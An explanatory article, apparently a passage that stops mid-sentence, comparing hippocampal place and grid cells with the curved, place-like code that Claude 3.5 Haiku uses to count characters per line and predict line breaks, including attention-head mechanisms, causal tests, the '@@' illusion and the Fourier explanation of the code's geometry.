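# Place-cell-like codes for quantities in language models, and whether they extend beyond counting text

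## What are place cells and grid cells, and how can a transformer store a quantity?

Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Researchers first found them in the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each cell covers a limited area, and neighbouring areas overlap, so the set of active cells indicates where the animal is. The same scheme works for any quantity that varies along a scale. In a place-like code, each unit responds to one limited range of values, and neighbouring ranges overlap.

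In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described such a code in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model tracks the number of characters on the current line with a family of internal units, each active over its own range of counts, and they compared these units to place cells.

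Language models also have to handle table columns, written numbers, dates and many other quantities. The code for character counts could extend to these in three senses. The model might represent another quantity with the same shape, use the same internal parts for it, or put it through the same computation, and any one of these could be true without the others.

### Place cells and grid cells

The first evidence for place cells was slight. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 units (a unit is the electrical signal of what appears to be one neuron) in 23 rats that moved about on a raised platform of 24 by 36 cm. Eight units fired only, or fired most, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and faced a particular direction. Some also required other conditions. The clearest of the eight fired only when the rat faced one end of the platform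 while an experimenter held it lightly but firmly by the shoulders, and switching off the lights stopped the unit from firing. Based on these eight units, they proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of space.

The usual description of such a cell is its tuning curve, the average activity at each value of a quantity. Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, calculate it as

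f(x) = S(x) / (N(x) · Δt)

Here S(x) is the number of spikes (electrical pulses) the cell fired while the rat was at position x, and N(x) is the number of times the tracking system found the rat there. Δt is the interval between two readings, a twentieth of a second in their recordings. If a cell fired 30 spikes during two seconds at one spot, its rate there is 15 spikes per second. Dividing by time corrects for the extra spikes recorded in places where the rat spends longer. On a track, the tuning curve of an ideal place cell is a single bump.

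One cell's firing rate leaves the rat's position ambiguous, because a cell firing at half its maximum rate could mean the rat is on either side of the peak. Combining cells with overlapping bumps removes much of this ambiguity. The simplest method that Zhang and colleagues discuss multiplies each cell's tuning curve by the number of spikes the cell has just fired, adds up the results, and takes the highest point of the sum as the rat's position. Suppose two cells have broad, equally tall bumps with peaks at 40 cm and 60 cm. If each fires four spikes, the sum peaks at 50 cm. If the first fires more than the second, the sum's peak moves towards 40 cm. Together, the cells can therefore represent positions between their individual peaks.

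This simple sum often gave a broad estimate with several peaks when applied to 25 cells from a rat running a figure-eight maze. Methods that calculate the probability of each position from the spikes did better, especially when they also required the position to change smoothly over time. Recording more cells also helps. Wilson and McNaughton (1993), in *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space*, predicted rats' movements from recordings of 73 to 148 neurons, and extrapolated that about 130 cells would give an accuracy of 1 cm over one second.

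Zhang and colleagues note that x could be any external variable with which the neurons' activity varies, not only a place. The same analysis therefore carries over to a count of characters.

It is a simplification to say that each place cell fires in only one place. *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus* (Park, Dvorak and Fenton, 2011) reports that place cells have several firing fields in large enclosures, including a box of 1.8 by 1.4 m. A single cell's firing could then indicate any of several positions, and only the population as a whole identifies the right one.

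Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, the main source of cortical input to the hippocampus. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded there while rats ran in a circular enclosure two metres across. Each grid cell fired at many separate spots, so one cell's firing could not by itself identify the rat's location. The spots lay at the corners of equilateral triangles that covered the floor. Neighbouring spots were 39 to 73 cm apart, depending on the cell, but the spacing hardly varied within a single cell. Cells close together in the brain shared the same spacing and orientation, but their grids were shifted relative to one another, so a small number of cells covered the whole floor. In one dimension, a grid cell's tuning curve is a row of evenly spaced bumps.

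When a grid cell fires, the rat could be at any of the spots where that cell fires. Adding more cells with the same spacing does not help, because their joint pattern repeats at that spacing too. Hafting and colleagues suggested that the brain might resolve this ambiguity by combining grids of different spacings. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) treated such a combination as a way of writing numbers and worked out how much it can store.

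### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is an integer that stands for a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a newline. The integer doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains, and the input doesn't include the length of each line, so the model has to infer both from the sequence.

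For each token, the model keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's entry in a lookup table. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. To use a character count, the model must store it in the residual stream in a form that later layers can read.

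Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The query-key part of a head determines how much weight it gives to the current token and each token before it. It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a "query" and each of these tokens' vectors by another to get a "key". The inner product of the query with each key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output-value part determines what information the head copies. It applies another linear map to the same tokens' vectors, averages the results using the weights, and adds the average to the current token's residual stream. For example, a head might give almost all its weight to the last newline and copy information about the line that ended there.

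Most transformer layers also contain a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately.

### Tools for finding a quantity

The individual numbers in a residual stream seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for meaningful directions in the space of possible vectors. A sparse dictionary is a trained tool that does this without advance instructions about what to find. It rewrites a vector x as approximately

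x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is the activity of that direction on the current input. A feature is one of these directions together with its activity. Training rewards the tool for reproducing x accurately while leaving nearly all the activities at zero. Gurnee and colleagues got most of their results from a dictionary of 10 million features, only a small number of which are active on any one token.

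Sparse dictionaries include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the vector they receive; transcoders, which predict the output of part of the network from that part's input; and crosscoders, which find features that several layers share. With any of them, one can average a feature's activity over the tokens at each character count to get a tuning curve, much as one would for a neuron in a rat.

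With a linear probe, the researcher first chooses a quantity, then trains a linear model to read it from the activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's numbers plus a constant. Another version returns a probability for each possible value. A successful probe shows that the information is there and easy to read, but not that the language model uses it. To test that, researchers must remove part of an activation (ablation) or replace it with the corresponding part from another input (patching), then see whether the model's predictions change.

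Principal components help show the shape of a code. Averaging the activation vectors of all tokens that share a character count gives one point per count in a space of thousands of dimensions. The principal components are the perpendicular directions along which these points vary most, in descending order. If the points lie on a straight line, one component captures all the variation. A circle needs two, and a curve that keeps bending into new directions needs more. The curve that the activations trace as the count increases is a simple case of a feature manifold, the general term for such curves and surfaces.

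### Four ways to store a number

Suppose a network has to store a whole number from 1 to 60, and the number is 42.

A network can store a number as length along one direction, so that 42 is a vector 42 units long and a linear probe can read the number by measuring that length. Some neurons work in a similar way. Fiete and colleagues give the example of the neurons that control horizontal eye position, whose firing rates all rise in proportion to the angle of gaze. A wide range of numbers is hard to store this way because the vectors get longer while neighboring numbers stay one unit apart. The vector for 60 is sixty times as long as the vector for 1, but noise of about one unit makes 42 and 43 hard to tell apart.

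A transformer can store a quantity by giving each possible value its own direction. For the numbers 1 to 60, it reserves 60 perpendicular directions and stores 42 as a 1 in the forty-second position and a 0 in the other 59. This keeps the numbers distinct, but it takes 60 dimensions and doesn't represent how close numbers are, so 42 is as far from 43 as it is from 7. Fiete and colleagues compare this to an alphabet with a separate letter for each number. You would need a lookup table to tell which of two letters stands for the larger number.

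**Overlapping bumps.** This is the place-like code. Take six units with peaks at 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55, and let each unit's activity fall in a straight line from 1 at its peak to 0 at a distance of 10. The number 42 is 7 away from 35 and 3 away from 45, so those two units have activities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the code is

(0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0)

Multiplying each unit's peak by its activity and adding the results recovers the number: 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 45 = 42. The code for 43 is almost the same, with 0.2 and 0.8 in the same positions, while the code for 7 shares no active unit with either. Only nearby numbers therefore have similar codes. Because the activities are graded, six units are enough for 60 values, but noise limits how finely the code can separate neighbouring numbers. Doubling the range at the same resolution takes twice as many units.

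A transformer can store a quantity in a periodic code, in which units respond at regular intervals of the quantity, as grid cells do. With periods of 3, 4 and 5, the network stores the remainders from dividing the number by each period. For 42, these are 0, 2 and 2. No other number from 1 to 60 has the same three remainders; the next one that does is 102.

The pattern repeats after the least common multiple of the periods, so periods of 3 and 4 distinguish 12 positions, and adding a period of 5 raises this to 60. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 distinguish more than a million positions. Real grid cells are noisy and their periods are not whole numbers, so this arithmetic does not apply to them exactly. Fiete and colleagues conclude that the cells' combined capacity still far exceeds the range of any single grid.

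A network can store each remainder as a point on a circle, using two numbers per circle. For 42, the point is at the start of the period-3 circle, halfway round the period-4 circle, and two fifths of the way round the period-5 circle. Addition is easy because the network can update each remainder separately. Adding 5 to 42 changes the remainders from (0, 2, 2) to (2, 3, 2), the code for 47.

In the periodic code, a small mistake can have a large effect. If the network misreads the last remainder of 42 as 4 instead of 2, it gets 54. In the place-like code, a small error in one activity moves the estimate only slightly. A periodic code can guard against misread remainders if it can represent more numbers than it needs. Many combinations of remainders then correspond to no number in the range in use, so the network can reject them.

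These codes are easy to confuse with only a linear probe. A probe recovers the number perfectly from the first two codes and almost perfectly from the bumps, since the sum that recovered 42 above is itself a linear probe. It fails over the full range only for the periodic code. Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream explained 98.5% of the variance in character count, even though the model does not store the count along a single line. Tuning curves distinguish the four codes much better. Activity that rises steadily with the number points to the first code, a spike at a single value to the second, one broad bump to the third, and a row of regularly spaced bumps to the fourth.

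## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku count the characters in a line?

Source code, old emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited length. A model that predicts the next token in these documents must also predict the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their main example is a prompt about engineers choosing a chemical element. Its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word is "aluminum".

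The limit is 50 characters per line, and the last line has 42, which leaves 8. The word needs 9, one for the space and eight for the letters, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a second version of the prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which needs 4 characters and fits.

The prompt doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines, each of which gives only a range. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" fits only if it is 51 or 52.

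Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes on the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They used sparse features to find which quantities the model represents separately. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features raise or lower the activity of others as the model makes one prediction. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, the model first uses the lengths of individual tokens to compute the character count of the current line and the width of the earlier lines. It combines these to estimate the characters remaining, then compares that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write.

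To study these steps on more than one prompt, they took varied prose, removed the newlines, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed limit. The limits ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every limit, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### The code for the count

Two features in the model's early layers were active on the word "called". One seemed to respond to character counts of roughly 35 to 55, and the other to counts of roughly 45 to 65. The true count was 42, just below the second range, so these ranges don't have sharp cutoffs. To find similar features, Gurnee and colleagues computed every feature's tuning curve, which shows how its activity changes with the count. Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count.

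Together, the ten features form a place-like code in which two are active for most character counts. Features for higher counts respond to wider ranges, and dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar ranges.

The same code is visible without a dictionary. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 mean residual stream vectors at layer 2, one for each count from 1 to 150. The points form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The bends can be explained mathematically by how many values the model has to fit into a few dimensions.

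The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from only the ten features and averaged the results in the same way, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the ten feature directions. Each feature marks a point along the curve, and a count between two neighboring points activates both features.

The linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts character count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do this well even when the counts lie on a curve. For example, 150 counts could lie on a helix of radius 1 that makes a full turn every 50 counts and rises by 0.01 per count. A probe could then recover every count exactly from the height alone, even though height accounts for only 16% of the variance among the points. Neighbouring counts would be about 0.13 apart, and nearly all of that distance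 would be around the circle, in directions the probe doesn't use.

The same caution applies to other models. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows in vision models that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when there is a large curved structure that it doesn't measure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) trained probes on a language model to recognise different means of a bell-shaped distribution. The probes were accurate near the values they had learned, but their accuracy fell with distance along the curve, so no single direction described the whole range.

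An R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters if all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common. Gurnee and colleagues measured a similar error with a different kind of probe, a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts. Trained on the residual stream after layer 1, it had a root mean squared error of 5. They take this as a sign that the code itself is noisy, which fits the wide ranges of the features. In the aluminum prompt, the word is only one character too long to fit, so an error of 5 would often reverse the answer. Probes trained on successive early layers become more sharply tuned, so the model has a better estimate to use later on.

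### From token lengths to a character count

A token's entry in the model's lookup table reflects the token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the entries of all tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lie roughly on a circle that also rises and falls in a third dimension. The researchers also found overlapping features for short, medium and long tokens. Some common tokens activate none of these features, perhaps because features specific to those tokens carry the length instead.

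The model then has to add the lengths up, starting from the last newline. Attention heads compute weighted averages, and an average of token lengths says nothing about how many tokens there are. The newline provides a way round this. In a simplified scheme that Gurnee and colleagues describe, a head gives a fixed small weight α to every token since the newline and leaves the rest of its weight on the newline. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and each other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction d whose length is the token's number of characters. After j tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓⱼ, the output is

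α · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) · d

With α = 1/20 and tokens of 5, 4 and 6 characters, the output is 15/20 = 0.75 units long. The newline is an "attention sink", a token that receives the attention weight not assigned to other tokens. The scheme breaks down after 1/α tokens, here 20, because no weight is left. It also puts the count on a straight line, which the model doesn't do.

The heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, use the newline as a sink in a rougher way. Each head puts all its attention weight on the newline for a certain number of tokens, which differs from head to head, and then spreads it over a limited stretch of recent tokens. The weight left on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, and multiplying that number by the average token length, about four characters, gives a rough character count. The lengths of the tokens in the stretch then correct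 this estimate up or down.

Take the head that Gurnee and colleagues label L0H1, for layer 0, head 1. It puts its weight on the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads it over the previous four to eight tokens. Its output raises the evidence for some counts and lowers it for others:

| Where L0H1 puts its weight | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| On the newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
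| On other tokens, of average length | about 40 | |
| On other tokens, mostly under 4 characters | 10 to 35 | above 40 |
| On other tokens, mostly 5 characters or more | above 40 | 10 to 35 |

The first row makes sense because when the newline gets full weight, at most three tokens follow it, and these usually total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30. When the newline gets no weight, the line has about eight tokens or more, and eight tokens come to 40 characters at five characters each. When the head divides its weight between the newline and other tokens, its output is a blend of its outputs in these two cases.

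Suppose the words, the number and the comma in the last line of the aluminum prompt are one token each. Then "called" is the eighth token, and L0H1 should have little or no weight left on the newline. Its default of 40 is already close to the true count of 42. Tokens on this line average slightly more than five characters, so the correction would raise the estimate a little.

L0H1 can't distinguish a line of 10 tokens from a line of 20, because in both cases its attention has moved off the newline. Other heads shift their attention later and cover longer lines. The heads' combined output also produces the curve. In the first three principal components, each layer 0 head writes along what looks like a straight line, but the heads become active at different points. Suppose one head writes in direction a during the first 20 characters, and a second writes in direction b during the next 20. Their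 sum moves along a and then turns towards b. With more heads and gradual transitions, the path becomes a smooth curve in several dimensions.

Five attention heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from layer 1, for a total of eleven, raises this to 0.97. The layer 1 heads also correct for token length, but they can read the estimate from layer 0 and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues left the multilayer perceptrons out of this analysis because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much. Their account of counting in these two layers is therefore close to complete, but it omits the perceptrons' smaller effect.

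The model measures the width of finished lines in a similar way. It stores the result on the newline tokens, in a separate family of features that respond to ranges of widths. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of the heads involved are different because the method has to change when the current token is itself a newline and the sink is the previous newline.

### Comparing the count with the width

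The count is now in the residual stream of the current token, while the width is in the residual streams of earlier newlines. An attention head can compare them through its query and keys. If c(i) is the code for a count of i, and w(k) the code for a width of k, the head's score for a newline is

score(i, k) = (W_Q c(i)) · (W_K w(k))

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For the score to signal that the end of the line is near, it has to be highest when i is slightly below k.

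A circle is the simplest illustration of how a head could do this. If count i and width k are at angles of 2i and 2k degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head whose matrices rotate the counts by 16 degrees aligns them. The same rotation aligns any count with the width that is 8 characters larger, such as 72 with 80. One fixed linear map therefore detects one fixed distance from the end of the line, whatever the line width is. On this circle, the score falls by only 9% from its peak if the distance is off by 12 characters. A curve that bends more tightly gives a sharper peak, and softmax then exaggerates the differences between scores.

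Gurnee and colleagues found such a map, which they describe as a "twist", in several attention heads that they call boundary heads. They trained one probe for each line width, as they had for each character count, and compared the directions of the two sets of probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the probe for each count was most similar to the probe for the same width, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After they multiplied the count probes by a boundary head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, the greatest similarity rose to about 1, and each count now best matched a width slightly larger than itself. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern, so not every attention head aligns the probes this way.

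A boundary head attends more to the newline as the current line approaches its limit. The head's output-value part then writes information about the distance to the limit into the current token's residual stream. Because the query-key part handles only the offset, the same method can work with other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars.

The model needs more than one boundary head because each head's match weakens on both sides of its best distance. A head that matches best at 11 characters remaining gives the same score at 5 and at 17, but "aluminum" fits only when 17 remain. A single place cell firing at half its maximum rate leaves a similar ambiguity. As with place cells, the solution is to use several with different offsets, so that one boundary head can distinguish distances that another scores the same.

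Gurnee and colleagues show that the outputs of three of these heads change most over different ranges of characters remaining. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, and is similar at 5 and 17. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but the sum of the three heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced points. In the aluminum prompt, with 8 characters left, the first and third heads are the most informative. Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head first and correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others. Several layers contain such groups, usually with about three heads each.

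The result is another place-like code, for the number of characters left in the line. Each feature in it responds at certain distances from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues liken these features to boundary cells, neurons that fire at certain distances from a wall.

### Deciding whether the word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the features for the approaching boundary are active regardless of the next word. Later features also depend on the next word. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the prediction is a late one that activates when the next word would run over the limit. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers the probability of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary.

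This feature belongs to a family of "break predictors". An opposing family of "break suppressors" activates when the next word just fits and lowers the probability of a newline. Some features in both families also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This is useful if the model has predicted the wrong next word, because any word that fits on the line must be short.

To see how the model combines the two lengths, Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each set bends only moderately. This makes the lengths easy to compare. If the model stored both along one direction and added them, eight characters remaining and nine needed would give 17, and so would nine remaining and eight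 needed, although the token fits only in the second case. With perpendicular directions, these cases are separate points, (8, 9) and (9, 8), on opposite sides of the line where the two lengths are equal. In the model's activations, a flat plane separates the combinations that need a line break from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues derived the plane from averages, so they tested it on individual tokens from real data. It predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. So, given a random token that precedes a newline and a random token that doesn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors arise because the plane uses only three dimensions. Others arise because the model can't always predict the next word, whereas the averages were computed as if it could.

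The model doesn't seem to use the more general strategy of moving probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the newlines from a prompt and comparing the model's predictions with those at the end of a line in the original. If the model only moved probability from long words, the relative probabilities of the short words should have stayed about the same, but the two sets of predictions were quite different.

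The line length remains useful after the break. If a line ended early, the next word must have been too long for the remaining space. In the aluminum prompt, eight characters were left, so the next word has at least eight letters, and "aluminum" has exactly eight. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a family of features that represent how many characters remained when the previous line ended, and these features help it predict the first word of the new line.

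### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model relies on the count, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations directly.

In the ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues took the leading principal components of the 150 mean vectors and set the activation's components along them to zero in one early layer. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. A subspace can contain several kinds of information, so the damage could come from losing something other than the count. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share its directions.

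A substitution test is more specific because it changes the count to another value instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count and added the mean vector for a different count c:

new activation = old activation − μ(42) + μ(c)

The researchers substituted a different character count into the model's activations in three adjacent early layers. They did this on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", setting the count on "also" six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. The substitution changed whether the model predicted a newline, and changing only the six leading components was enough to produce this effect. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the text's meaning and the word to come, so the model must be using the count in those six dimensions. The main limitation is that this result comes from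 one prompt.

Both tests also worked on the estimate of characters remaining. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in that estimate. Removing them mainly harmed newline predictions, and substituting a different value changed the prediction on the aluminum prompt. The model therefore depends on both the count and the estimate that the boundary heads compute from it.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) provides some causal evidence from another model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It set the model the same task and removed the three leading components of the count at layer 5. The model's line breaks then missed their target by many more characters at every width tested. The evidence from most other models is weaker, because studies such as T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) read the count with probes and describe that evidence as correlational.

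### Two characters that disrupt the count

The mechanism also suggests a way to mislead the model without directly editing its activations. Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads on other kinds of text, including git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file and use the string "@@" as a delimiter. In these diffs, some heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended to the "@@" instead. This is sensible in a diff, because the count may need to start somewhere other than the newline.

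Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, while keeping the line length the same. Some of the heads' attention weight shifted to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. They compare this to a visual illusion, where a misleading cue changes how long a line looks.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would confuse the model, they inserted 180 different pairs at the same positions. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. Most pairs changed this moderately and left the newline as the most likely token, with no clear difference between pairs that repeated one character and pairs that contained two different ones. A small number lowered the probability far more, and most of those looked like code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that received more attention from the heads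 tended to lower the newline's probability more. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation across pairs, and some other property of code symbols could contribute.

The effect also appeared when the prompt explicitly asked the model to compare two lengths, regardless of the order of the answer options. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one, as expected if the count restarts at the "@@".

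The illusion doesn't isolate the current line's count as cleanly as the substitution test does. The heads that changed their behaviour normally link one newline to the previous one, which is also how the model measures the width of finished lines. The "@@" could therefore disturb the model's estimate of the limit as well as its count for the current line.

### What the account leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible. They also did not study words of more than one token, where the model has to know the length of the whole word before it writes the first part. Nor did they study special cases such as links in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, where some characters may not count towards the visible line.

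The largest gap is how the model combines the lengths of many earlier lines, nearly all somewhat shorter than the limit, into one estimate of the line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The aluminum prompt can't distinguish these possibilities. Its two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, so either method gives a width from 47 to 49, and "aluminum" is too long in either case. A document whose line width changes partway through would distinguish them. After a change to shorter lines, using the longest line would keep the estimate too high, while an average would gradually fall.

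## Why would a network bend a number line into a curve?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts as points on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, though it could have stored them as lengths along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between resolution (how easily the model can tell neighbouring counts apart) and capacity (how many dimensions the code takes up).

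### Resolution and capacity

A code that stores the count as a length needs very long vectors for high counts, and normalisation makes those counts hard to tell apart. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a transformer rescales each vector to a standard length. If the vector held only the count, rescaling would erase it, because the vectors for 1 and 150 point the same way. In practice, the vector also holds other information, say 50 units in a direction perpendicular to the count. The count then survives rescaling as an angle, arctan(count/50). Going from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 1.1°, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.1°. Longer steps don't help much, because a straight line covers at most half a turn. If 150 counts were spread evenly over that half turn, neighbours would be only 1.2° apart.

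Giving each count its own perpendicular direction puts every pair of counts 90° apart, but it takes 150 dimensions and represents uncertain estimates weakly. Claude's estimate of the count is typically off by about 5, so suppose the model spreads its estimate equally over the eleven counts from 37 to 47. With perpendicular directions, the average of those eleven vectors is only 0.30 times as long as each of them. If neighbouring counts had similar vectors, the average would stay close to full length and still point in roughly the direction for 42.

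A curve in a few dimensions lies between these extremes. Engineers face a similar problem when sending a continuous value over a noisy channel. *Curves on torus layers and coding for continuous alphabet sources* (2012) represents the value as a point on a curve drawn on a sphere. A longer curve puts more distance between neighbouring values, so noise of a given size causes a smaller error. But different parts of the curve must also stay far apart, so the method uses long curves that could be thickened into a wide tube that doesn't overlap itself.

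The same trade-off appears in neuroscience. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) notes that when a curve folds back on itself, values on opposite sides of the fold become easier to confuse. Neighbouring values stay as easy to separate as before. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) distinguishes small local errors from "threshold errors", in which noise moves the estimate to a distant part of the curve. Narrower tuning curves reduce local errors by making the curve longer, but they also make threshold errors more likely.

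### Where ringing comes from

In Claude, as two counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors falls, turns negative, and later rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the signal-processing term for ripples around a sharp peak. They found it in the mean activation vectors, the probes and the feature directions.

Ringing follows from trying to fit a narrow peak of similarity into a few dimensions. The mathematics is simplest if the counts lie on a circle, so that there are no ends. With 150 counts, neighbours are 2.4° apart. Suppose the similarity between two counts should depend only on the angle d between them, and should be high for neighbours and zero for all other pairs. Any such function of d can be written as a sum of waves, its Fourier series:

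f(d) = a₀ + 2a₁ cos d + 2a₂ cos 2d + 2a₃ cos 3d + …

Each wave takes up a fixed number of dimensions. For counts at angles x and y,

cos n(x − y) = cos nx · cos ny + sin nx · sin ny

The right-hand side is the inner product of two points on a circle, so each frequency n needs two dimensions, and the constant a₀ needs one. A network with only a few dimensions has to drop most of the frequencies.

The best waves to keep are those with the largest coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues show this by putting the desired similarities in a table with one row and one column per count. Each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients. Keeping the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues gives the k-dimensional code with the smallest total squared error over all pairs of counts.

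For a very narrow peak, the first few coefficients are nearly equal. Treating them as exactly equal and keeping five dimensions gives the code

v(x) = √(1/5) · (1, √2 cos x, √2 sin x, √2 cos 2x, √2 sin 2x)

and the similarity between two counts becomes

K(d) = (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

| Angle between two counts | Difference in characters | Similarity K |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 36° | 15 | 0.65 |
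| 72° | 30 | 0 |
| about 104° | about 44 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 60 | 0 |
| 180° | 75 | 0.2 |

The desired similarity was zero for all distant pairs, but K falls to −0.25 and then rises to 0.2 because the space has only five dimensions. Five counts spaced 72° apart have mutually perpendicular vectors, which span all five dimensions. The vector for a count halfway between two of them must therefore be a combination of these five. Its squared similarities to the five add up to 1, and the two nearest account for only 0.84. The other 0.16 comes from the three distant counts, whose similarities are −0.25, −0.25 and 0.2.

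Having few dimensions does not by itself force the similarity below zero. The function (3 + 4 cos d + 2 cos 2d)/9 uses the same five dimensions and never turns negative, because it gives less weight to the faster waves. But its peak is wider, falling to half its height at 56° (23 characters), compared with 44° (18 characters) for K. With the same number of dimensions, a sharper peak therefore comes with negative similarity.

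Measurements across Claude's layers fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate probes after each of layers 0 to 3 and compared the similarity curves at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. The peaks narrowed and the ringing strengthened from layer to layer.

The same waves explain the bends. The counts form a circle when plotted with only the slowest sine and cosine. Adding one wave of double frequency as a third dimension makes the circle rise and fall twice on each lap. Faster waves also make the curve longer. Six dimensions can hold frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and with equal weights the curve is about 2.2 times as long as a circle of the same radius. Neighbouring counts are then 5.2° apart, compared with 1.2° on the straight line. The slow waves are still needed, because frequency 3 alone would give a periodic code. The curve would trace the same circle three times, and a count would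 be indistinguishable from those 50 and 100 characters away.

### From a circle back to a line

Real character counts don't wrap around, so a count of 150 should not resemble a count of 1. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out both cases for word embeddings, the vectors that simple language models assign to words. For evenly spaced values on a circle, they derive sine and cosine pairs with whole-number frequencies, as above. For values on a line with two ends, they assume that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The code still consists of sines and cosines, but the frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and the curve is an open loop. In both cases, the slower waves have larger amplitudes.

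Their analysis also shows why a linear probe can recover a quantity so well from such a curve. The probe works if a weighted sum of the waves approximates a straight line. On an open interval, a single sine wave that rises from its lowest to its highest point across the range fits a straight line with an R² of 0.986, about the same as the probe's 0.985 on Claude. For the closed case, Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as faster waves are added.

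### Why a rotation can compare two counts

The boundary heads twist the count curve so that it slides along the width curve. This would not work if the model stored each quantity as a single number, because the attention score would then be the product of the count and the line width. For a count of 42, the score would be 2,100 at a width of 50 and 4,200 at a width of 100. It would keep growing with the width, so it would not peak when the count nears the width.

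In the Fourier code, a fixed linear map can shift every count by the same amount. To add s to every angle, the map rotates the plane of the first frequency by s and the plane of the second frequency by 2s:

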